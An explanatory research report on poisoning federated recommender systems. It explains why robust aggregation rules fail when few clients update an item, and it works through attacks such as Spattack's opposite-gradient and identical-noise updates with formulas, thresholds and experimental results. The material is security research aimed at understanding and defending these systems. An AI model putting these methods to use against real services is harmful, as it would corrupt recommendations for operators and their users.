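# Poisoning federated recommender systems: why robust aggregation is weak when few clients update each item

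## How does a federated recommender learn, and what normally protects it from malicious clients?

A recommender system predicts which films, games, songs or products a person will want by learning from records of what many people have watched, played or bought. The company running an ordinary recommender collects those records on its own servers, whereas a federated recommender leaves them on users' devices. Each device trains on its user's history and sends a central server only model updates, which are proposed changes to the numbers that make up a shared model. The server merges these updates into a new version for everyone. This approach adapts federated learning, a general way of training one model across many devices without collecting the data stored on them. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,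 2025) traces the first federated recommender to 2019.

Leaving the data on devices protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking whether an update came from a real viewing history or from a script. Anyone can open an account on a shopping or streaming site, so an attacker can register many accounts, join the training and send false updates. This is a form of poisoning, the corruption of a model through the material it learns from. The usual protection is a robust aggregation rule, a formula for merging updates that should still give a reasonable result when some of them are false. Researchers designed these rules for federated learning in general, where every device helps set every number in the model. In a recommender, only a few devices may update a given item, so a small number of fake accounts can outnumber the real accounts updating it.

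### One round of training

A client is one user's device or account taking part in training. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical client as a phone or laptop with limited computing power that holds one person's data. The largest systems have around a million clients.

Much of the research on attacks uses a simple model called matrix factorisation. It gives every user and item an embedding, which is a short list of numbers (32 in the experiments of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues). To score an item for a user, the model takes the dot product of their embeddings, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It then recommends the items with the highest scores. All clients share the item embeddings, while each user's embedding stays on that user's device.

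A round starts when the server sends the current item embeddings to all clients or a random sample of them. Each client then needs positive examples of what to recommend, which come from its user's history, and negative examples of what to leave out. It picks the negatives at random from items the user has never touched, a practice known as negative sampling. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, pick one negative for every positive, and they report that researchers usually use no more than four because higher ratios reduce accuracy. The random picks also help protect privacy, because when a client uploads changes for items its user never opened, the server has a harder time telling which ones the user did open. According to Mi and colleagues, too few picks expose the user's tastes, while too many slow the connection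 and make the recommendations worse.

Next the client computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the current embeddings fit its examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use Bayesian personalised ranking, which compares items in pairs. For a user with embedding u, an item j from the history and a sampled item k, the loss contains the term

−ln σ(u·v_j − u·v_k)

where v_j and v_k are the two item embeddings and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term shrinks as the score of item j rises above the score of item k. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead use binary cross-entropy, which takes one item at a time:

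−[x ln x̂ + (1 − x) ln(1 − x̂)]

Here x is 1 for an item in the history and 0 for a sampled one, and x̂ is the model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. This term becomes very large when x̂ is close to the wrong end of that scale.

The client uses the loss to compute gradients, which give the direction in which moving each embedding would increase the loss. Training moves the embeddings the opposite way. Take a user with embedding (1, 0.5), a film from the user's history with embedding (0.2, 0.4), and a sampled film with embedding (0.6, 0). The films score 0.4 and 0.6, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. Under the pairwise loss, the gradient is −0.55 times the user embedding for the watched film and +0.55 times the user embedding for the sampled film. If no other client sends an update and the learning rate (the size of the step) is 0.1, the scores become 0.47 and 0.53. A few more rounds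 will put the films in the right order.

Both gradients in this example are multiples of the user's embedding, as they would be with cross-entropy loss. Two users with different tastes who watched the same film will therefore push the film's embedding in different directions, even when both are honest.

The client changes its user embedding by the same method and keeps the result. It uploads only the item gradients. For each item j the server then computes

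v_j ← v_j − η · Agg(the gradients it received for item j)

where η is the learning rate and Agg is the aggregation rule. With no defence in place, Agg is a plain sum or average. The server sends out the new embeddings and the next round begins.

Neural versions replace the dot product with a small network that takes the concatenated user and item embeddings, passes them through several layers, and returns a score. The network's weights are part of the shared model, along with the item embeddings. Every client uses the network for every score it computes, so every client in the round has a meaningful update for all of the network's weights. However, a client has meaningful updates only for the embeddings of items in its own training data.

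### What an attacker knows, can do and wants

Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send any update, alone or in collusion with others. The term comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. This report uses "malicious" to mean the same thing. The malicious share is the fraction of all clients, including fake accounts, that the attacker controls. In a test with 3,753 real users, a 5% share means adding 197 fake ones.

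Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. At one extreme, an omniscient attacker sees every honest client's update before choosing the false ones. This is hardly realistic for a service with many users, but a defence that survives such an attacker should survive weaker ones too. At the other extreme, Zhang, Li and colleagues assume the attacker has only what any participant must have: the learning rate, the structure of the model, and the shared model itself in rounds where the server selects one of the attacker's accounts. Their attacker sees no honest user's embedding, gradients or history, and has no list of which items are popular. Other attacks fall in between and assume, for instance, that some users' histories are public.

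*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker alters training examples and lets the normal software compute the update, from model poisoning, in which a compromised client writes the update directly. Most attacks on federated recommenders use model poisoning. Real users interact with a few dozen items, so an account that sends gradients for thousands looks suspicious. Some studies therefore cap the number of items that each fake account may alter.

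An attacker may try to make the model bad for everyone (an untargeted attack) or to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone (a targeted attack). In a recommender, a targeted attack nearly always means getting a chosen item shown to more people. Sun and colleagues consider targeted attacks harder to detect because the operator seldom knows in advance what the attacker is after, whereas a general loss of quality shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures.

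### How studies keep score

To measure accuracy, researchers usually hide one interaction per user, often the latest, and check whether the trained model recommends it. HR@K, the hit ratio, is the share of users for whom the hidden item lands in the top K. nDCG@K also rewards higher positions. With one hidden item, a hit in first place scores 1, a hit in third place 0.5 and a hit in tenth place about 0.29, and nDCG@K is the average score over all users.

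These figures depend heavily on the test procedure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rank the hidden item against only 100 randomly chosen items that the user has not interacted with, because ranking the full catalogue takes too long. Random guessing would then give an HR@10 of about 0.10. A ruined model scores roughly the same, although an attack can push the score lower by making the model rank hidden items worse than chance. Their unattacked matrix-factorisation model scores 0.41 on the MovieLens-100K dataset, while Zhang, Li and colleagues report 0.57 for matrix factorisation on the same data with their own loss and settings. An attacked model's score is therefore informative mainly when compared with the unattacked score from the same paper.

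The main measure for targeted attacks is the exposure ratio, ER@K. It is the percentage of honest users whose top K recommendations include the attacker's item, excluding users who have already interacted with it. If 900 honest users have never played a game and it appears in the top ten for 90 of them, its ER@10 is 10%. When there are several target items, researchers average their ratios. Obscure items start very close to zero. In matrix-factorisation tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, randomly chosen targets had an ER@10 of 0.23% on MovieLens-100K before any attack, and 0.00% on the larger MovieLens-1M.

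Studies of these attacks often use the same few public datasets. The two MovieLens sets record people's film ratings, which the studies reduce to a yes or no for each user and film. The Steam set records activity on a video game platform. The counts below come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, and the averages are calculated from those counts.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Average per user | Average per item |
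|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 106 | 59 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 166 | 270 |
| Steam | 3,753 | 5,134 | 114,713 | 31 | 22 |

More than 93% of the possible user–item pairs are empty in every one of these sets, and in Steam the figure is 99.4%.

### Seven updates, seven rules

Suppose seven clients each send a gradient for the same number in a model. Six are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The seventh is malicious and sends −10. The server's next step depends on its aggregation rule.

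The **mean** of all seven updates is −0.49, which has the wrong sign, so the model moves away from where the honest updates would take it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make any weighted sum of the updates equal any value, provided it knows the other updates. To make the average exactly −5 here, an attacker would send −41.6.

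With the **coordinate-wise median**, the server sorts the values and takes the middle one, which is 1.0. Changing −10 to −10,000 would not change the median. For a whole embedding, the server takes the median of each position separately.

**Trimmed mean.** The server drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end removes the −10 and the honest 1.5, leaving an average of 1.02. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They point out that only the trimmed mean needs an upper bound on the malicious share in advance.

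**Krum**, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one client's update and discards all the others. With n clients, of which the server expects up to f to be malicious, it sets aside the f updates farthest from each candidate, adds up the squared distances to the rest, and picks the candidate with the smallest total. If the totals included every update, two colluding clients could control the choice. One would send an enormous update to drag the centre of the whole group far from the honest updates, and the other would send exactly that centre. In the example, the totals are 0.34 for 1.1, 0.40 for 1.0, and more than 600 for −10, so Krum returns 1.1. This is the version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023); the original sets aside f + 1 updates and would have returned 1.0. For embeddings, Krum measures distance across the entire list of numbers at once.

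In **Multi-Krum**, the server computes the same totals as in Krum and averages the m updates with the lowest totals. With m = 6, the average includes all the honest clients and comes to 1.1. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a slower variant, which reruns Krum for every pick, is robust, but they left the one-pass version open. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that the one-pass version is robust.

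**Bulyan.** Two honest updates that differ by 0.1 in each of 10,000 positions are exactly as far apart as two updates that match everywhere except for a gap of 10 in one position. An attacker can therefore hide a large change in a single position from a rule that compares distances. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argued that for this reason a proof of convergence is not enough, since training can converge to a poor model. Bulyan, as *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, works in two steps. It runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the update it picks each time, until it has n − 2f updates. Then, at each position, it takes the median of those updates and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. In the example, Krum picks 1.1, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.9, and the fifth pick is a tie between 0.8 and 1.5. If 0.8 wins, the median is 1.0 and the three nearest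 values average 1.0.

In **norm clipping**, the server sets a maximum length M and shrinks any longer update to that length by dividing it by max(1, length/M). With M = 2, the honest values stay the same and −10 becomes −2. The average is then 0.66, which has the right sign but is well below 1.1, because clipping reduces the false update's influence without removing it.

### Where the guarantees stop

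The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the fraction of malicious inputs at which it can no longer guarantee a sensible result. It is zero for the mean, since one malicious client can ruin the result, and one half for the median. If three of seven values are malicious and set to −10, the median is still an honest value, but with four it is −10. A trimmed mean tolerates malicious clients up to the share it trims from each end, which must be less than half. Krum and Multi-Krum also need an honest majority, and the original proof for Krum requires slightly more, n > 2f + 2, where f of the n clients are malicious. Bulyan adds further safeguards but has a lower limit of about one quarter, which *A Little Is Enough* (2019) gives as (n − 3)/4 malicious clients. Norm clipping has no such threshold. Each extra malicious client adds another pull of at most M, and enough of them will outweigh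 the honest clients.

Below these limits, the rules can work well in ordinary federated learning. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits across 40 machines and gave 5% of them wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the mean, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwriting from 3,383 people, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. A limit somewhat above the length of most honest updates stopped a targeted attack while barely reducing accuracy. Both studies tested particular attacks, and a different attacker might have done better.

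The guarantees of the median, the trimmed mean and the Krum family assume that honest updates are the majority for every parameter and that they resemble one another. Bareilles and colleagues capture both assumptions in one ratio, the squared distance between a rule's output and the average honest update, divided by the honest updates' average squared distance from that average. When f of n clients are malicious, no rule can bring the worst-case ratio below f/(n − 2f). For 100 clients, this bound is 0.06 with 5 malicious, 2 with 40 and 24.5 with 49. The error an attacker can cause grows steeply as the malicious share nears one half, and at any share it grows with the disagreement among honest clients.

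Specific rules do worse than the floor. By the bounds in the same paper, with 5 malicious clients in 100, the worst case is between 1.07 and 6.2 for Krum, and between 0.22 and 1.9 for Multi-Krum when it averages 95 updates. Krum's higher range makes sense because it returns a single client's update, which can be some way from the average even when that client is honest.

Robust aggregation assumes that honest clients send similar updates, which is a strong assumption to make about people's devices. Yin and colleagues assume that every machine's data come from one common distribution, and Blanchard and colleagues require the spread of honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient. The true gradient shrinks as training nears its end, so this requirement becomes harder to meet and attackers have more opportunity. In a recommender, the honest gradients for an item depend on the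 tastes of different users, so there is little reason to expect them to agree closely.

Attackers in ordinary federated learning have exploited this disagreement for years. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the model steps in the wrong direction even though most clients are honest and one of them sent that value. *A Little Is Enough* instead sends false values that stay within the normal spread of honest ones. In the seven-client example, a malicious client that sent 0.8 instead of −10 would be hard to tell from an honest one, and a small push in the same direction every round adds up. The paper reports that this method also gets past Bulyan, because it works against both of the rules that Bulyan combines. *Attack of the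 Tails* (2020) built targeted attacks that passed norm clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. Krum sometimes helped the attacker by discarding honest updates and keeping the poisoned one.

In these examples the attackers remained a minority. Federated learning usually ensures this through dense aggregation, in which every client can send a meaningful update to every parameter. An attacker with 5% of the clients then sends, on average, 5% of the updates to each parameter, though the share varies with which clients the server samples in a round. The scoring network in a neural recommender is aggregated densely, but item embeddings are not, because only the clients with a given item in their training data send a meaningful update for it.

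## Why can a few malicious clients outnumber honest ones on an unpopular item?

In the Steam dataset, the average game has 22 players out of 3,753 users. Suppose a game has only 12 players, and the server updates its embedding using only the clients that have played it. An attacker then needs 13 fake accounts to outnumber the real players. That is about 0.3% of all clients, far below the share at which the median, Krum or Bulyan would break down in ordinary federated learning.

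Two papers model this imbalance mathematically, one by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues and the other by Zhang, Li and colleagues. The first counts only the people who have used an item, while the second also counts honest clients that train on it as a negative example. On some datasets, counting these extra clients changes whether an item is considered safe.

### Dense and sparse aggregation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call aggregation sparse if the shared parameter vector has at least one element for which only some clients can produce a valuable update, and dense otherwise.

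Under a literal reading of this definition, a whole model is sparse if it has even one item that some clients never train on. Applying the definition separately to each part of the model, such as the scoring network and the item embeddings, is more informative.

Engineers encountered this structure before anyone studied it as a security problem. *Federated Submodel Optimization for Hot and Cold Data Features* (Ding, Niu et al., 2021) describes systems in which the full embedding table is too large for a phone. Each client therefore downloads a "submodel" with the whole scoring network and the embeddings of the items in its own data.

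### Why the server cannot simply fill the gaps with zeros

A robust rule such as the median needs one value from every client. The obvious way to fill in missing values is zero-padding, which treats a client with no update for an item as having sent a zero.

Adding zeros leaves a sum unchanged but shrinks an average. Ding and colleagues give the example of an item that appears in the data of 1% of clients. If the server averages over all clients, the item's embedding trains 100 times more slowly than that of an item in every client's data. In a simplified two-parameter problem, they show that the parameter shared by all N clients reaches its best value in one step, while a parameter used by only one client keeps a fraction (1 − 1/N)^r of its initial error after r rounds. With 100 clients and 100 rounds, 37% of the error would remain.

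The effect is worse for the median. Suppose 5 of 100 clients have watched a film and each sends a gradient of −0.3. If the other 95 count as zeros, the average is −0.015, which has the right sign, but the median is exactly 0, so the film's embedding does not move. The median changes an embedding only when more than half of all clients push it in the same direction, which rarely happens in a catalogue of thousands of items.

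Krum would also work badly on padded updates. It returns one client's update, so each round would change only the items in that client's training data. It would also tend to pick clients with short histories, because updates that are mostly zeros are close to each other.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting embedding as skewed towards zero. More exactly, the zeros shrink the update, so the embedding stays near its starting value. In their experiments, the starting values are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01, so an embedding that never changes stays close to zero and carries almost no information about the item.

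A padded median is very hard to attack because five malicious clients cannot move the film's embedding. But this robustness is useless, since the five honest clients cannot move it either, and the model never learns anything about most of its catalogue.

The server can fix this with per-item aggregation, applying the rule for each item only to the gradients that clients sent for it. The median of the film's five honest gradients is now −0.3, and the embedding learns at full speed. Ding and colleagues correct the ordinary average in a similar way, multiplying each parameter's averaged update by N/n_j, where n_j is the number of clients whose data involve that parameter. This made training converge faster in their tests on film ratings, product reviews, tweets and data from the retailer Alibaba.

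The correction was designed for speed rather than to resist attackers, and it weakens security. For an item in 1% of clients' data, it makes every update count 100 times as much, including false ones. The server also cannot easily tell which clients belong in an item's group, because the real histories stay on users' devices. A fake account can therefore join the group by sending a gradient for that item.

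### How many malicious clients it takes

With the plain mean, one malicious client is enough to control the average, just as in dense aggregation. Proposition 1 of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applies this to single items. If a malicious client knows the honest gradients for an item, it can send the negative of their sum and make the average zero. One client can freeze all the item embeddings by doing this for every item in every round. For a popular item, the false update must be very large. For example, if 500 honest gradients average 0.1, it must be −50.

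Robust rules are where sparse aggregation makes a difference. Suppose d honest clients and f malicious clients send updates for an item, and the rule has breakdown point a. The rule loses its guarantee once the malicious fraction exceeds a:

f / (d + f) > a

Multiplying out gives f > ad + af, and rearranging gives

d < f(1 − a)/a

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues take d to be the item's degree, the number of users who have interacted with it. The median's breakdown point, a, is one half, so f malicious clients can defeat it on any item with a degree below f. Bulyan's is about one quarter, so they can defeat it on any item with a degree below 3f. Measured as a share of all clients, the breakdown point therefore varies by item and is lowest for the least popular items.

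The trimmed mean does particularly badly. In ordinary federated learning, a server that expects 5% of clients to be malicious might trim 5% of the values from each end. An item then needs at least 19f honest updates to withstand f malicious ones. In the Steam dataset, a 5% malicious share is 197 clients, so an item would need at least 3,743 honest updates, and the dataset has only 3,753 users. Trimming more would help, but for many items even the largest possible trim, just under half at each end, would not be enough.

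Whether malicious clients can outnumber honest ones on an item depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share of all clients. If all clients take part in every round, 51 fake accounts outnumber the honest players of a game with 50 players, whether the service has a thousand users or a million. Popular items become better protected as a service grows, but a large service can still have items with very few users.

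An item above the threshold can still be unsafe. The lower bound from Bareilles and colleagues, f/(n − 2f), gives the smallest worst-case error that any rule can achieve, relative to the disagreement among honest clients. If d honest clients update an item, n is d + f and the bound becomes f/(d − f). With 197 malicious clients, the bound is about 0.06 if all 3,753 users send updates for the item, 0.25 if 1,000 do, 0.97 if 400 do and 66 if 200 do. The guarantee is therefore weak even when an item receives twice as many honest updates as malicious ones.

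### From one item to a whole catalogue

How many items are vulnerable depends on how popularity is spread. In most catalogues, a few items have many users and a long tail of items has few. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the most popular 15% of items attract more than half of all interactions in both MovieLens-100K and Amazon Digital Music, which has 169,781 interactions between 16,566 users and 11,797 items.

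Zhang, Zhang and colleagues model this spread as a power law, in which the share of items with degree x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. Writing the share as C·x^(−β), with β greater than 1, the share of items with a degree above some value T is

∫ C·x^(−β) dx from T to infinity = C·T^(1−β)/(β − 1)

Every other item has a degree below T. Setting T to the threshold f(1 − a)/a gives Proposition 2, according to which the attacker can break down at least this share of all item embeddings:

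1 − [C/(β − 1)] · [f(1 − a)/a]^(1−β)

In the paper's Steam example, an attacker who controls 5% of clients has 197 of them and can send up to 197 malicious gradients for each game. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, so almost the entire catalogue is at risk if the server aggregates gradients by their median.

Even 37 malicious clients (a 1% share) could outnumber the players of an estimated 91% of the games. If the lowest degree is 1, then C equals β − 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 − T^(1−β). Fitting this to the 97% figure alone gives a β of about 1.66, which implies the 91%. Neither number comes from the paper. The estimate is rough because the fitted curve implies an average of about 30 players per game, while the real average is 22.

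### The malicious share of an item's updates

Zhang, Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using probabilities. Let m be the malicious share of all clients, and let p be the chance that an honest client has the item in its training data. If the server selects s clients for a round, it can expect sm malicious updates for the item, assuming that every malicious client sends one. It can expect s(1 − m)p honest updates. The malicious fraction is therefore

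m / [(1 − m)p + m]

The number of clients selected cancels out. When p is 1, every honest client updates the item and the fraction is m, as in dense aggregation. As p falls, the fraction rises towards 1.

If 5% of clients are malicious and 1% of honest clients train on an item, the attacker sends 84% of the item's updates. The attacker's share falls to about 10% if half of the honest clients train on the item. A very small attack can still fail on an unpopular item. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and 1% of honest clients train on the item, the attacker sends about 9% of the updates.

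The fraction reaches one half when p equals m/(1 − m). This matches the median's threshold above, with p in place of the item's degree divided by the number of honest users. The two papers define an item's honest clients differently.

### Honest updates for items that nobody has used

The degree of an item leaves out negative sampling, which gives even a film that nobody has watched some honest updates.

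Zhang, Li and colleagues include this in p. If a user has interacted with an item, the chance that the client trains on it is 1. Otherwise the chance is

q·h / (V − h)

where h is the number of items in the user's history, V is the number of items in the catalogue and q is the number of negatives the client draws for each positive. They call the result very small, because most histories are short compared with the catalogue. How small it is turns out to vary a great deal.

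The table below gives estimates for an item with no interactions. The figures come from putting each dataset's average history length into the formula, with one negative per positive as in both papers, but neither paper reports them. The estimate of p is slightly low because users with very long histories raise the true average.

| Dataset | Chance p that an honest client trains on the item | Honest clients expected to do so | Malicious fraction of updates at m = 1% | Malicious fraction of updates at m = 5% | Value of m at which the fraction is one half |
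|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 6.7% | 63 | 13% | 44% | 6.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | 4.7% | 282 | 18% | 53% | 4.5% |
| Steam | 0.6% | 22 | 63% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.09% | 14 | 92% | 98% | 0.09% |

Steam is much more exposed than MovieLens-100K because its average user has interacted with 31 of 5,134 games, compared with 106 of 1,682 films in MovieLens. A Steam client therefore draws fewer negatives and spreads them over more items.

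With one negative per positive, the last column equals the fraction of all possible user–item pairs that appear in the dataset. In MovieLens-100K that fraction is 6.3%, so on average it takes a malicious share of 6.3% to match the honest updates for a film that nobody has watched. In Steam it takes 0.6%, or about 23 accounts.

These numbers change how Proposition 2 should be read. A 5% share in MovieLens-100K is 49 malicious clients, which outnumber the honest ones on every film with fewer than 49 viewers if only viewers are counted. But clients also update the films they draw as negatives, so even an unwatched film can expect about 63 honest updates, and with the median most of those films should keep an honest majority. That majority would be thin, so the guarantee would be weak, and some films would be drawn too rarely to have a majority at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues follow the setup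 from *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022), in which each client draws its negatives once and keeps them throughout training, so those films would remain short of honest updates. In Steam, counting negatives hardly matters, because it adds only 22 honest updates against 197 malicious ones.

The honest updates for an unwatched film all come from clients that treat it as something not to recommend, so they work directly against an attacker's attempt to promote it. These updates give the model little information about who might like the film.

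Drawing more negatives would force an attacker to control a larger share of clients. With four per positive, the malicious share needed to reach one half rises from 0.6% to about 2.3% in Steam and from 6.3% to about 21% in MovieLens-100K. When Zhang, Li and colleagues raised the ratio from one in MovieLens-100K, accuracy measured by HR@10 improved at first and fell below its starting level only at 11 or more. However, clients would have to send larger updates, and the extra negatives would do little to protect an item in a catalogue as sparse as Amazon's.

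### What the arguments leave out

Proposition 2 assumes that every malicious client can update every item in every round. In their tests, Rong and colleagues instead capped each fake account at 20 to 100 items, with a default of 60.

A cap like this sharply reduces the number of items an attacker can control at once. With 197 accounts and 60 items each, an attacker on Steam can send 11,820 item updates per round. Outnumbering the 22 honest updates on a game with no players takes 23 malicious ones, so an attacker who chose only such games could control about 510 of them, or 10% of the catalogue instead of 97%. Games with players would take more updates each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers with a cap, which they set at the largest number of interactions for any honest client. That cap is looser than 60 if even one user has more than 60 interactions.

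The cap does not protect an item from a targeted attack. An attacker who wants to promote one game can use one slot in every account for it, so all 197 accounts will still send an update for that game. The long-tail argument is therefore stronger for targeted attacks than for attempts to ruin the whole model.

Proposition 2 also gives every item equal weight, but users interact with some items much more than others. About 154 Steam games, or 3%, have more than 200 interactions each, so together they have more than 30,000, at least a quarter of the total. If the embeddings of the other 97% were ruined, the model could still make reasonable recommendations from these popular games, as long as the damaged items did not crowd them out of users' lists. Whether they are crowded out depends on what the attacker sends, so it can't be determined just by counting the items on which malicious clients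 are the majority.

Zhang, Li and colleagues' argument against the median has a different weakness. They start from the requirement that fewer than half of the clients updating an item be malicious, which means that p must exceed m/(1 − m). They then set m to 50%, the largest malicious share that the median can tolerate in ordinary federated learning. This gives p > 1, which is impossible for a probability, so they conclude that the median is ineffective.

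The argument proves that the median can no longer tolerate a malicious share of 50% on any item, but not that it fails at 5%. The median keeps an honest majority on an item as long as the malicious share of clients is below p/(1 + p), which is about 9% when p is 10% and about 1% when p is 1%. At a malicious share of 5%, p only needs to exceed 5.3%. Many items in a dense dataset meet this condition, and in one of the paper's experiments the median stopped the attack at a 5% share.

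### When only some clients take part in a round

The fractions so far are averages. If the server hears from every client in every round, as in the algorithm of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the attacker chooses how many malicious updates an item receives, and the number of honest ones hardly changes. Large services usually select a sample of clients instead, so the ratio of malicious to honest updates varies from round to round.

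Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) point out in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that in ordinary federated learning, too, a sample of clients can contain a malicious majority even when most clients overall are honest. In such a round, no rule that uses only that round's updates can reliably tell malicious clients from honest ones. The chance of avoiding such a round throughout training shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

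Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many clients a server must sample per round. Sampling only one gives the attacker control of the model whenever that client is malicious. If 5% of clients are malicious, the chance of avoiding this for 100 rounds is 0.6%. By their formula, the server needs 26 clients per round when 10% are malicious, or 17 when 5% are, for a 99% chance that a suitably tuned aggregation rule never has to handle more malicious clients than it can tolerate over 500 rounds. In their experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

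Zhang, Li and colleagues select 256 clients per round for MovieLens, which would be ample under dense aggregation. But for a single item, only the selected clients that send an update for it count. In MovieLens-100K with a 5% malicious share, an unwatched film would receive about 16 honest updates and 13 malicious ones in an average round. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that malicious updates would outnumber honest ones in about one round in six, even though they make up only 44% of the total over time. At 44%, the formula from Allouah and colleagues would require well over a thousand updates for the film in every round, but only about 112 clients have any to send.

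When data is sparser, the clients selected in a round may include no honest client that updates a given item. Zhang, Li and colleagues select 1,024 clients per round in their tests on Amazon Digital Music. If 5% of clients were malicious, an item with no interactions would receive about 51 malicious updates per round and, on average, less than one honest update. In roughly four rounds out of ten, it would receive no honest updates. Selection can also help the honest clients, because an attacker with few accounts will often have none in the round, and honest clients can then undo some of the damage.

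Two methods from ordinary federated learning address unlucky samples. Otsuka and colleagues store each client's most recent contribution and aggregate the stored contributions of all clients, including those not selected, so the server always works with the overall mix of honest and malicious clients. In an image-classification test with 20% of clients malicious and 10% taking part in each round, their method was the most accurate of those they compared. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) instead clips the change in each client's gradient between steps, which limits the harm even in a round where every selected client is malicious.

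Neither method would restore an honest majority on most tail items in a dataset like Steam. Keeping old contributions helps when most of the clients that update an item are honest but the sample happens to miss them. Under a 5% attack, about 90% of all clients with an update for an unplayed Steam game are malicious, so the full record would have as large a malicious share as the sample. Clipping would limit the damage in each round, but the attacker would hold the majority in nearly every round and could keep pushing in the same direction.

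## How do malicious clients stop the system from learning?

An attacker who sends most of the updates for an item still has to decide what to put in them. In an untargeted attack, the attacker aims to make recommendations worse for everyone. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *FedAttack* that a company might do this to a competitor.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write the aim as an optimisation problem. In every round, the attacker looks for the false gradients that maximise

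Σ [L_i(after the round) − L_i(before the round)]

where L_i is the loss of honest client i and the sum covers all honest clients. They do not solve this problem directly. Instead they follow two rules of thumb, which are to send gradients far from the true ones and to disrupt as many items as possible. They call the resulting family of attacks Spattack. A targeted attack in *Phantom Subgroup Poisoning* (2025) has the same name but manipulates recommendations for one chosen group of users, so "subgroup Spattack" is a clearer name for it.

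### Opposite gradients and random noise

Spattack has four variants. They differ in whether the attacker can see honest gradients and in how many items each account may update.

| Variant | Sees honest gradients | Items per account | What the accounts send |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-D | Yes | All | The opposite of the honest gradients |
| O-S | Yes | At most as many as the heaviest honest user | The opposite of the honest gradients |
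| L-D | No | All | Identical random noise |
| L-S | No | At most as many as the heaviest honest user | Identical random noise |

To send opposite gradients, the attacker adds up the honest gradients for an item, reverses the sign and divides the result equally among its accounts. If five honest clients each send −0.3 for a film, their sum is −1.5, so three malicious clients would each send +0.5. The eight updates add up to zero, and the film's embedding does not change. Users' devices keep training their own user embeddings, but the item embeddings stay at their random starting values, so the recommendations do not improve.

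The false gradients for an item add up to the same total however many malicious accounts send them. With the plain mean, one account should therefore do as much damage as a hundred, in line with Proposition 1. Extra accounts only make each false gradient smaller and harder to notice.

An attacker who cannot see honest gradients sends noise, drawing each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the accounts send the same noise for a given item, because much of it would cancel out if each account drew its own. The sum of 116 independent draws has a standard deviation of about 11, compared with 116 for the sum of 116 copies of one draw.

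This noise is much larger than honest gradients. User embeddings start with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the pairwise loss multiplies them by about one half at the start of training, so a typical entry in an honest gradient is around 0.005. Suppose 116 malicious clients send noise for an average Steam game, which can expect about 44 honest updates once negative samples are counted. The noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than 100 times the size of a typical honest entry. Unlike opposite gradients, which hold an embedding still, noise moves it to a new random position every round and destroys the results of earlier training.

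The capped variants cannot cover the whole catalogue, so each account draws its list of items at random, with popular items more likely to be drawn. Items with more honest updates therefore receive more malicious ones. Unpopular items are the easiest to outnumber, but an attacker doesn't need a majority against the plain mean, and damage to popular items affects more users. The "limited" attacker in L-S does need to know roughly which items are popular, which is easy to find out on a site that displays sales or play counts.

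### What Spattack does to an undefended recommender

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the variants on matrix factorisation with 3% of clients malicious, which meant 29 accounts on MovieLens-100K, 186 on MovieLens-1M and 116 on Steam. The server combined client updates by taking their plain mean, and the attack ran for all 200 rounds of training.

| | MovieLens-100K HR@5 | HR@10 | MovieLens-1M HR@5 | HR@10 | Steam HR@5 | HR@10 |
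|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.251 | 0.405 | 0.312 | 0.463 | 0.573 | 0.693 |
| O-D | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.168 | 0.069 | 0.129 |
| O-S | 0.059 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.175 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| L-D | 0.072 | 0.160 | 0.092 | 0.194 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| L-S | 0.102 | 0.216 | 0.101 | 0.214 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
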